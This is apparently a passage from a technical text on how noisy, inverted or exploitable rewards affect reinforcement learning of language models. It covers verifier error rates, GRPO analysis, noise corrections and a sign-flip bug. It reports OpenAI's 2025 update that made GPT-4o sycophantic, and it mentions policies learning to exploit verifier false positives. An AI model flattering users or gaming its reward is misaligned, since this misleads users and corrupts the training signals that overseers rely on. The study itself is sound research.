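Chatbot users also give praise and correction, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, that made it noticeably more flattering and agreeable. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on these ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

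OpenAI considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledged that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI's account supports the view that the ratings contributed, but it does not separate their effect from that of the other changes, so it gives no basis for estimating how much.

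A thumbs-down does not show what the user disliked. Someone might reject an answer because it contains a false claim, is too long, refuses a request or tells them something true but unwelcome. If a person asks whether their business plan is sound and rejects an accurate list of its flaws, a reward based on that click penalises the accuracy along with everything else in the answer. A written reason could distinguish these cases.

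Ratings also leave out most users' opinions when few people click. Suppose 1,000 people see a candid answer and another 1,000 see a flattering one, with the following results:

| Answer | Satisfied users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 700 | 7 (1% of the satisfied) | 15 (5% of the dissatisfied) | 32% |
| Flattering | 500 | 20 (4% of the satisfied) | 5 (1% of the dissatisfied) | 80% |

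More people were satisfied with the candid answer, but the flattering one got far better ratings because people who liked it were more likely to leave a rating and people who disliked it were less likely to. Collecting more ratings would not correct this, since the same kinds of people would keep responding. Ratings can also mislead because some raters are wrong more often than right, or want to manipulate the model.

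Silence is much less useful here than it was with the virtual dog. Of the 1,000 people who saw the candid answer, 978 did not rate it, and 71% of those 978 were satisfied, compared with 70% of all 1,000. To learn what people who don't rate answers think, a developer could ask a random sample of users what they liked or disliked and follow up with those who don't reply.

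## Rewards with random errors

Random errors are the simplest kind of mistaken reward. A verifier's errors are random when its chance of being wrong depends only on whether the attempt was right. Such a verifier is a noisy channel from the true reward to the observed reward, and it is completely described by two error rates, one for right attempts and one for wrong attempts.

Let ρ₊ be the false-positive rate and ρ₋ the false-negative rate. A wrong attempt, whose true reward is 0, earns an observed reward of 1 with probability ρ₊. A right attempt earns 1 with probability 1 − ρ₋. One formula covers both cases:

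$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho_+ + J\,r, \qquad J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

Here r is the true reward, r̃ is the observed reward, and J is Youden's J, the acceptance rate of correct attempts minus that of incorrect attempts.

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.7. The learner that answers 102 to 17 × 6 with probability 0.4 then has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.38. A right answer receives 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so their average advantages are +0.42 and −0.28. With a perfect verifier they would be +0.6 and −0.4, so the errors multiply both by 0.7. The false-positive rate adds 0.1 to the average reward of every answer, so subtracting the baseline removes it.

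GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that this division cancels J, because it removes any rescaling of the rewards. But random errors rescale only the average reward. The individual rewards are still 0 or 1, and their standard deviation doesn't shrink by a factor of J. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the errors multiply GRPO's average update by

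$$J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones. In the example this factor is 0.71. At a pass rate of 1% it would be only 0.23, because 1,000 attempts would then produce about 99 accepted wrong answers and 8 accepted right ones.

Hou also points out that Adam, a common optimiser, divides each update by the typical size of recent ones. This can restore the size of the steps but can't make their direction more reliable.

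### The cost in bits and in attempts

A channel's capacity is the largest average amount of information that one use of it can carry. A verifier that flips each verdict with probability ε, whether the attempt was right or wrong, has a capacity of 1 − H(ε) bits. The learner gets that much when half its attempts are right.

| Verdicts flipped | J | Capacity in bits | Attempts needed, compared with a perfect verifier |
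|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.03 | 25 times |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

Flipping a fifth of the verdicts therefore removes almost three-quarters of the information. The loss is proportionally greater on hard questions. At a pass rate of 1%, a verdict carries 0.081 bits if the verifier makes no errors, but only 0.012 bits, about 15% as much, if it flips 20% of its verdicts.

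The last column of the table is 1/J². Each attempt by a language model pushes the policy in a slightly different direction because each text is different, so the pushes scatter even with a perfect verifier. At a pass rate of 50%, random flips multiply the average push by J but leave the scatter about the same. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so a push J times as large takes 1/J² times as many attempts to measure equally well. At other pass rates, this figure is only approximate.

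Checking each answer several times can reduce the number of attempts needed if the verifier's errors are independent. If each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. Repeated checks are worthwhile when checking an answer takes much less compute than generating one.

### Speed and destination

Rad and colleagues asked whether random errors only slow learning down or also change where it ends. Let w be the share of the policy's probability that goes to wrong answers. In GRPO, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ̃. With one right and one wrong answer, an update lowers the wrong answer's logit in proportion to w(1 − w) times this gap, and a change in the logit changes w in proportion to w(1 − w) again. The result is

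$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma(w)}\,\bigl[w(1-w)\bigr]^2$$

where η is the step size and t counts training steps. Every other factor on the right is positive as long as the policy gives both kinds of answer, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, the share drifts without any systematic change.
- If J is negative, the share rises towards one.

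Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive J change how fast the learner improves but not the result it eventually reaches. They estimate that halving J doubles the training needed. This is correct for a verifier with 25% flips when half the answers are right, but their equation implies a much larger slowdown later in training. When only 1% of answers are wrong, the rewards from this verifier have a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.10 without errors, and the learner improves at about one-ninth of the error-free speed. In the long run, w shrinks in proportion to 1/t if the verifier makes any false negatives and to 1/t² if it makes none.

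The equation also suggests that the pass rate determines which type of error is worse. Suppose J is 0.3. At a pass rate of 15%, the factor J/σ̃ is 1.45 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.69 if they are all false positives, so false positives slow learning more. At 95%, the factors are 0.66 and 2.47, so false negatives slow it more. The two are equally harmful at 50%.

This fits the runs by Rad and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

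| J | False positives / false negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% / 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% / 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% / 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% / 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 13.4% |

With J at 0.3, the model improved 40% as much as in the clean run when the errors were false negatives and 23% as much when they were false positives. These results support the prediction about speed but provide little evidence about final accuracy, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, before it was clear whether the runs would reach the same level. Rad and colleagues take no position on what accuracy the noisy runs would eventually have reached.

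*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether more computation closes the gap by training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with deliberate reward errors and varying the number of attempts per question. The accuracy gap persisted, and extra attempts brought sharply diminishing returns. In the equation, however, extra attempts reduce the scatter around the average update but do not change the average. Closing the gap would take more training steps, so the result is stronger evidence against using extra attempts to recover accuracy than against the theory.

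In the same experiments, false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did, the opposite of the result on Python problems. A difference in pass rates could explain this, since grade-school mathematics is easier than the programming problems Rad and colleagues used.

### Experiments with flipped verdicts

The most striking evidence of tolerance comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO without a drift penalty. They flipped verdicts by question, so all four attempts at an affected question received the opposite reward. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, started at 5% and peaked at 75.85% with perfect verdicts and at 72.02% with 40% of the questions flipped. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

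Under the 1/J² rule, flipping 40% of verdicts should multiply the attempts needed by 25, but the runs levelled off within 150 steps. Lv and colleagues attribute this tolerance of noise to reasoning skills the model acquired in pretraining. If they are right, training had to supply only a few bits of information, which even a very noisy signal could carry. The scores are also peak values, which can make an unstable run look better than its final result.

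Llama-3.1-8B did far worse under the same treatment. Its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped to zero when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the equation predicts slow improvement. The equation describes small steps along the average update, but updates in a real run also vary randomly around that average. This variation might move a weak model to a point where it gives no right answers, leaving none to reinforce, but Lv and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

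Lv and colleagues expected that flipping the rewards of single attempts would only make rewards sparser, and so do less harm than flipping the rewards of every attempt at a question. Plesner and colleagues found signs of the opposite when they trained models with GRPO on short programming problems. Flipping every reward in a group, meaning all the attempts at one question, reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantages keep their proportions and shrink to 80% of their normal size.

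Suppose one of eight attempts is right. Without reward errors, its advantage is +2.65. Flipping the whole group's rewards 10% of the time reduces this to 2.12 on average. Flipping each attempt's reward independently at the same rate reduces it to 1.86, because wrong attempts are often rewarded too.

The two kinds of error differ more when all eight attempts are wrong. A whole-group flip leaves the eight rewards equal, so GRPO still makes no update. With independent flips, the verifier accepts at least one wrong answer in 57% of such groups, and if it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. These mistaken updates point in random directions and eventually cancel out, but until then they add noise to training.

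Plesner and colleagues scored programs by the average share of tests they passed, minus a small penalty for badly formatted answers. Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 late in training with perfect verdicts. Flipping the verdicts for whole groups lowered the late score by less than 1 point at rates up to 20%, by 2 points at 30%, and substantially at 40%. Flipping the verdicts on 10% of single attempts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, and flipping 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854.

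Most of these comparisons rest on a few runs and only 90 test problems. At 20% whole-group flips, the 95% confidence interval ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues caution that their results don't establish a general threshold for tolerable noise.

Hou compared using a verifier to train a model with using it to pick the best of several answers after training. A 1-billion-parameter model scored 18.3% on GSM8K before training and 44.4% after training with perfect verdicts. With 10% of individual verdicts flipped, two runs kept 91% and 106% of that gain. With 30% flipped, the figures were 61% and 83%, but these were measured on a different set of questions partway through training.

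When Hou used the same verifier to choose among 32 answers from the untrained model, selection achieved 57% of the possible gain with 10% of verdicts flipped, and 14% with 30% flipped. If one of the 32 answers is right, a perfect verifier always finds it. A verifier with 10% flips also accepts about three wrong answers, so a random choice among the accepted answers is right 27% of the time. Errors hurt selection more than training because selection depends on a handful of verdicts per question, while training averages thousands.

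### The effect of a drift penalty

Many developers penalise a policy for drifting away from a reference model, and random errors then change the destination as well as the speed. El Mansouri and colleagues analyse an idealised version of GRPO that solves for the best policy at each step. The pass rate p settles where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma}\right)$$

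Here p_ref is the reference model's pass rate and β is the strength of the penalty. The reward pulls the policy away from the reference model and the penalty pulls it back, but only the reward's pull depends on J.

Suppose the reference model has a pass rate of 40% and β is 1. With perfect verdicts, the pass rate climbs to nearly 100%. It settles at about 70% when 20% of verdicts are flipped, and at about 50% when 40% are flipped. Further training cannot raise these two rates, but weakening the penalty by lowering β to 0.1 raises them to above 99% and about 97.5%, respectively. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding a penalty to their equation.

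The experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues included such a penalty, and random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi note that those runs left out PPO's usual limit on the size of each policy change. Restoring the limit in a short test raised accuracy with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the errors and the penalty may not explain the whole loss.

### Correcting for known error rates

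A learner that knows a verifier's error rates can replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward whose expected value is the true reward. Jingkang Wang, Yang Liu and Bo Li introduced these surrogate rewards to reinforcement learning in 2020. The idea resembles earlier methods for supervised learning from mislabelled examples.

For the verifier with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the probabilities are:

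| | Observed reward 0 | Observed reward 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| True reward 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Let a be the surrogate for an observed 0 and b the surrogate for an observed 1. Wrong attempts must average 0 and right ones must average 1, so

$$0.9a + 0.1b = 0, \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b = 1$$

The solution is a = −0.14 and b = 1.29. In general, the surrogate is (r̃ − ρ₊)/J. The determinant of the table is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.7, which equals J. When it is zero, the equations have no solution.

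Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this a backward correction. It removes the bias but doesn't recover any lost information. The two surrogate rewards are 1/J apart, so their variance is 1/J² times that of the observed rewards. When 40% of rewards are flipped, the surrogates are 3 and −2, and the surrogate reward for a correct attempt averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 2.4.

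If the error rates are the same for every question, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel that factor. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, which they get by subtracting the variance that the flips add. They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The correction then restores the strength of the reward relative to the drift penalty.

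They tested it with Dr. GRPO and deliberate errors at known rates:

| Model and test | False positives / false negatives | Perfect verdicts | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
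| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10% / 20% | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

The correction helped in every row but recovered less than half of the loss in most of them. In one case the corrected Llama model beat the model trained on perfect verdicts, which removing bias can't explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also prevents overfitting. Alternatively, larger advantages may have weakened the drift penalty by comparison, which might have helped the clean run too.

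In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates from attempts they already know to be right or wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues show that about 8.8/(δJ)² attempts of each kind are enough to estimate J to within a relative error of δ with 95% confidence. For a relative error of 10%, that is about 1,800 of each kind when J is 0.7 and 22,000 when J is 0.2.

They estimated the rates for existing reward models on a fifth of GSM8K, and the correction then raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, where J was only 0.24, the correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another. They created the wrong answers for this calibration by changing numbers in correct solutions. A reward model may score these differently from a policy's own mistakes, which would make the estimated rates inaccurate.

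Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which reweights each attempt in the update and needs only the false-negative rate. In its simplest form, an accepted attempt gets the weight ρ₋ and a rejected one gets ρ₋ − 1. With the same verifier as before, these are +0.2 and −0.8. Right attempts average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The average update therefore points in the right direction whatever the false-positive rate is, with J times its normal length. No weight is larger than 1, so the variance doesn't grow as J shrinks. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction converged faster than the backward one and stayed stable under heavier noise.

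Gupta and Joshi estimated the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. They report that rechecking about 10% of rejections was enough. When the false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. The gains with real verifiers were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

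Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an attempt is right, or at least that the error rates are known for each kind of attempt. Even with the true error rates, the forward correction failed when the wrong verdicts came from an answer key containing a model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that the learner can exploit.

### Error rates of real verifiers

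The survey by Gupta and Joshi collects measured error rates from many verifiers. The table lists some of these rates and two measurements by El Mansouri and colleagues. The last column uses the 1/J² rule, which would hold if the errors were random.

| Verifier and task | False positives | False negatives | J | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
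| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 4.0 times |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 2.9 times |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 4.7 times |
| RM-Mistral-7B, programming | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 18 times |

Rule-based verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Across several mathematics datasets they accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. The acceptance rate also varies widely with their settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct, reworded answers.

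Programming tests tend to err the other way, because a small set of tests can miss a bug. The original tests for one set of short Python problems passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so a disagreement between two verifiers doesn't show which one is wrong.

Error rates can also vary widely with the question and the model that wrote the answer, which a single pair of rates doesn't show. One language model that judged answers without a reference answer rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. It caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, so J was at most 0.17 for the stronger model. A verifier tested before training may therefore become much less informative as the policy improves,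 although most of the evidence comes from fixed sets of answers.

Errors on the same question can also be correlated. In one measurement, a rule-based verifier's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight attempts, although the shared difficulty of the question may explain part of this.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors affects training more than their rate does. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it. *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* (2026) found that in arithmetic tasks, even systematic false negatives act much like random noise. The 1/J² rule is therefore likely to be least reliable when a verifier makes systematic false positives.

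### Noisy preference labels

People who compare two outputs also make mistakes, and random mistakes distort a fitted reward model predictably. If 20% of labels are flipped, a reward difference of 1 appears as 0.57, and a difference of 4 appears as 1.3. The ranking stays the same, but large differences shrink more than small ones. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended requests with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, then had GPT-4o compare the resulting models' answers to 200 requests. The model trained with the 85% reward model beat the one trained with the 75% reward model by 4 percentage points (wins minus losses), and the one trained with the 65% reward model by 25 points. Less accurate reward models also gave less varied scores, so accuracy alone may not explain the difference. Real labelling mistakes often depend on what the outputs contain, and Gupta and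 Joshi cite a 2026 study in which such mistakes significantly degraded a method designed to resist noise. In some of the study's tests, a method with no explicit protection performed better than the resistant one.

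## Inverted rewards

A judge who is right about 20% of answers gives as much information as one who is right about 80%, as long as the learner knows which kind it has. Reversing every verdict of the 20% judge produces an 80% judge, and the reversal doesn't change the amount of information because it can be undone. A judge who tosses a coin is right more often than the 20% judge but gives no information. The table shows this for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

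| How often the judge is right | J | Chance the reply is right if accepted | Chance the reply is right if rejected | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 20% | 80% | 0.28 |

If the 20% judge's errors are independent, three rejections of the same reply raise the chance that it is right to 98.5%.

The harm comes from misreading the judge. A learner that ignores the verdict and keeps its estimate at 50% has an average surprise of 1 bit when it learns whether the reply was right. Correctly treating the judge as right 20% of the time lowers the average to 0.72 bits. Mistaking it for a judge that is right 80% of the time raises the average to 1.92 bits, which is worse than ignoring it.

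The symmetry holds only when there are two possible verdicts. Suppose an adviser instead names one of the four replies to 17 × 6, and the learner considers all four equally likely to be correct. An adviser who is always right supplies 2 bits, but one who is always wrong supplies only 0.42 bits, because it rules out just one reply.

### What happens to a learner that trusts an inverted reward

A policy-gradient learner raises the probability of whatever earned more than expected, without estimating how reliable its verifier is. With the 20% judge, the reply 102 earns 0.2 on average and each wrong reply earns 0.8. If the policy starts with probability 0.4 on 102 and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the wrong replies, the expected reward is 0.56, so the average advantage is −0.36 for 102 and +0.24 for the others. These are the advantages from a perfect verifier multiplied by J = −0.6. The share of wrong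 answers then rises towards one, as the equation in the previous section implies.

The average update raises the preference for some wrong answers more than others. It lowers the preference for 102 by 0.144 and raises those for 96, 112 and 92 by 0.072, 0.048 and 0.024. Rad and colleagues show that when J is positive, GRPO concentrates the probability of right answers on whichever was most likely at the start and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong ones. When J is negative, their equations predict the reverse, and the probability of wrong answers concentrates on the policy's most common mistake, so this learner would end up always answering 96.

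Inversion also spoils the data. The verdicts of the 20% judge carry less and less information about which answers are right as the policy moves towards wrong ones:

| Pass rate | Bits per verdict from the 20% judge |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.012 |
| 0.1% | 0.0012 |

A learner that follows the 80% judge loses information at the same rate on its way to a pass rate of 99.9%, but this does little harm because by then the policy nearly always gives the right answer. The loss does more harm to a learner that follows the 20% judge, because it still has the most to learn when the information runs out.

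A perfectly inverted verifier gives every wrong attempt a reward of 1, so once the policy produces only wrong attempts, the rewards in each group are identical and GRPO makes no update. With the 20% judge, rewards still have a standard deviation of 0.4 when every attempt is wrong, but all of that variation is noise. GRPO still turns it into advantages of the usual size, which move the policy randomly among its wrong answers.

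A developer who discovers the inversion can reverse the sign and continue training. In the equation from Rad and colleagues, this changes only the sign of J, so the policy retraces its path and recovers in as many steps as it took to decline. A real run may take longer, because the policy has to produce a right answer before the reward can reinforce it. At a pass rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a right answer. Restoring a copy of the model from before the inversion is usually better. Saved attempts from early in the inverted run are also useful once their verdicts are reversed, because the policy was still giving many right answers then.

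### A sign error and a negated rubric

The best-known accident of this kind happened at OpenAI in 2019, when Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were using human preferences to train the language model GPT-2 to write text with a positive tone. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. They would normally have expected this to produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. Human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after the run finished.

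Inverting a right-or-wrong verifier trains a policy toward the mistake it was already most likely to make, because all mistakes earn the same reward. The reward in the OpenAI run was graded, so reversing it trained the model to produce the text that raters had been told to rate lowest. More detail about bad behaviour makes a reward more useful when its sign is correct, but it also makes a sign error more dangerous.

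*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) deliberately reversed a reward. It used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, each with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. Each criterion has a point value, negative if it describes something undesirable, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The researchers altered the rubrics in several ways, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each version, and scored the trained models on 500 other conversations with the original rubrics. They tried plain GRPO and their own method, RuscaRL, which shows the model parts of the rubric early in training and gradually withdraws them.

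| Rubric used in training | Score with plain GRPO | Score with RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Original | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| Half the criteria removed | 43.2 | 48.1 |
| High and low points swapped | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| Sign of every criterion reversed | 4.3 | 8.2 |

With half the criteria missing, the model still achieved 69% of the full improvement with plain GRPO and 75% with RuscaRL. Reversing the signs left it far below its starting score. Gupta and Joshi quote a score of 2.9 for the negated rubrics, which matches neither figure in the paper and may come from another version.

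Much of the difference between negated and incomplete rubrics is arithmetic. Negating every reward in a group negates the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so every GRPO advantage keeps its size and changes sign. Removing criteria weakens the reward but roughly preserves its direction. If the criteria were independent and equally important, a score based on half of them would have a correlation of 0.71 with the full score, compared with −1 for the negated score. Gupta and Joshi similarly liken the negated rubrics to a negative J and the incomplete ones to a smaller positive J.

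Training with negated rubrics hardly changed the model's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions. On MedQA, one such test, accuracy was 61.8% before training and 61.2% after plain GRPO with negated rubrics. The model seems to have learned to give worse answers without losing much medical knowledge. But training with the original rubrics raised the MedQA score by only half a point, so the test may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect of either kind of training.

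### Finding the sign

The sign of a reward is a single bit, and a few trusted labels are usually enough to find it. Suppose a judge is right either 80% or 20% of the time, and the developer considers the two equally likely. The developer tests the judge on answers already known to be right or wrong. Each verdict that matches the known label multiplies the odds that the judge is 80% accurate by 4, and each mismatch divides them by 4. After four matches and one mismatch, those odds are 64 to 1.

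A simpler rule is to reverse the judge's verdicts if most of them disagree with the known labels. The table shows how many labels this rule needs for at most a 1% chance of choosing the wrong sign.

| The judge is right either | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| 90% or 10% of the time | 5 |
| 80% or 20% of the time | 13 |
| 60% or 40% of the time | about 130 |
| 55% or 45% of the time | about 540 |

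Measuring J precisely takes many more answers than finding its sign. By the formula from El Mansouri and colleagues, estimating the 80% judge's J to within 10% would take about 2,400 right answers and 2,400 wrong ones.

The trusted labels must include both right and wrong answers, because a judge can have high overall accuracy even when J is negative. Suppose only 10% of attempts are right, and a judge rejects all of them and 95% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct 85.5% of the time, but J is −0.05, and training on its verdicts would make the policy worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse. Possible causes include a negative J and judging mistakes that the policy learned to exploit.

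The sign can also vary by topic. A judge who is right about 80% of algebra answers and 20% of geometry answers is right about 50% of the time on an even mixture of the two, which is no better than chance. Testing each topic separately would show that each verdict carries 0.28 bits in either topic.

Once the error rates are known, the backward correction from the previous section reverses the reward automatically. The 20% judge has false-positive and false-negative rates of 0.8, so the corrected reward is −0.33 for an accepted answer and +1.33 for a rejected one. The forward correction is unsafe here because it uses only the false-negative rate. It gives accepted attempts a weight of +0.8 and rejected ones −0.2, so right attempts average zero, wrong attempts average +0.6, and the policy would learn to give wrong answers. The forward correction is therefore safe only if J is known to be positive.

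#### Crowd annotators

People who pay crowds of online workers to label data face the same problem. Vikas Raykar and Shipeng Yu, who published a method for ranking such workers in 2012, defined a spammer as someone whose labels are unrelated to the truth, perhaps because they click at random. For labels with two possible values, their score for an annotator is

$$(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)^2$$

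Sensitivity is the share of positive items that the annotator labels positive, and specificity is the share of negative items they label negative. The expression in brackets is Youden's J. An annotator who tosses a coin scores 0, and the 80% and 20% judges both score 0.36. An annotator who is reliably wrong, through malice or because they misread the instructions, is therefore worth keeping, because the employer can simply reverse their labels.

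Without trusted labels, the employer can compare annotators with one another. If two annotators make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on positive and negative items, they agree with probability

$$\frac{1 + J_1 J_2}{2}$$

Two judges who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items, and so do two judges who are each right 20% of the time. A judge of one kind agrees with a judge of the other on 32%. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 68% of items and each agrees with Cara on 32%. Either Ann and Ben are usually right and Cara is usually wrong, or the reverse. No number of labels from these three people would be enough to tell which. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement usually start from the majority's label, so they in effect assume that most annotators do better than chance.

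#### Reversed preferences

Reversing preference labels has a similarly predictable effect. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every comparison makes the fitted reward model learn the negative of the true rewards. Swapping them in 80% of comparisons turns a true reward difference of 1 into an estimated difference of −0.57.

A model trained on fully reversed preferences can still contain the information needed to correct it. Suppose the policy has settled at the best trade-off between the reward and a drift penalty of strength β. It is then proportional to

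$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \;\text{ with correct labels,} \qquad \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta} \;\text{ with reversed labels}$$

Squaring the reference policy's probabilities, dividing them by the reversed policy's, and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the correct policy. In the arithmetic example, let 102 have a reward of 1, the other answers 0, and β be 1. Reversed labels cut the probability of 102 from 0.40 to 0.20, and the division brings it to 0.64, the same value that correct labels would have produced. Hamdan and Yuret used a related idea when they subtracted the log-likelihood of a model trained on wrong answers. With a much weaker drift penalty, the reversed policy would almost never produce 102, and someone who could see only the model's outputs, not its probabilities, could no longer measure how far the probability had fallen.

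More recent methods look for single comparisons that someone may have labelled the wrong way round. One approach trains several reward models and finds comparisons where their scores consistently contradict the recorded choice. The developer can then discard these comparisons or swap the two answers. Like checking agreement between annotators, this approach assumes most of the data have the right sign. It can also flag an unusual but sincere preference as an error.

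### Inferring what a person wants from what they do

The sign of the reward is much harder to find when the only evidence is someone's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate a person's reward function from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

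Suppose someone always orders tea when a café also offers coffee. Perhaps they prefer tea and choose what they like best. They might also prefer coffee and always choose what they like least. In general, define the opposite planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

A fully rational person with reward R behaves exactly like a fully anti-rational person with reward −R, so observing more of their choices can't show which reward they have. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this ambiguity remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Using a result from Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards, they show that an agent acting on its best guess about R could still suffer at least half of the largest possible regret.

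Simplicity is not a reliable way to choose between (p, R) and (−p, −R). Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs turns a program for one pair into a program for the other, so the lengths can differ only by a small constant. Even a small difference can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, and a difference of 10 bits would favour one explanation by about 1,000 to 1. But which of the two is shorter depends on details of the programming language. Code that searches for the smallest number is no longer than code that searches for the largest, and a table of penalties takes no more space than a table of rewards.

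Simplicity also favours some explanations that nobody would accept. In one, the person has a reward of zero for everything, and the planner outputs their actual behaviour. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do, so every action is perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such explanations are about as short as any that fit the behaviour, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Including a program's running time in the measure of complexity doesn't remove the problem.

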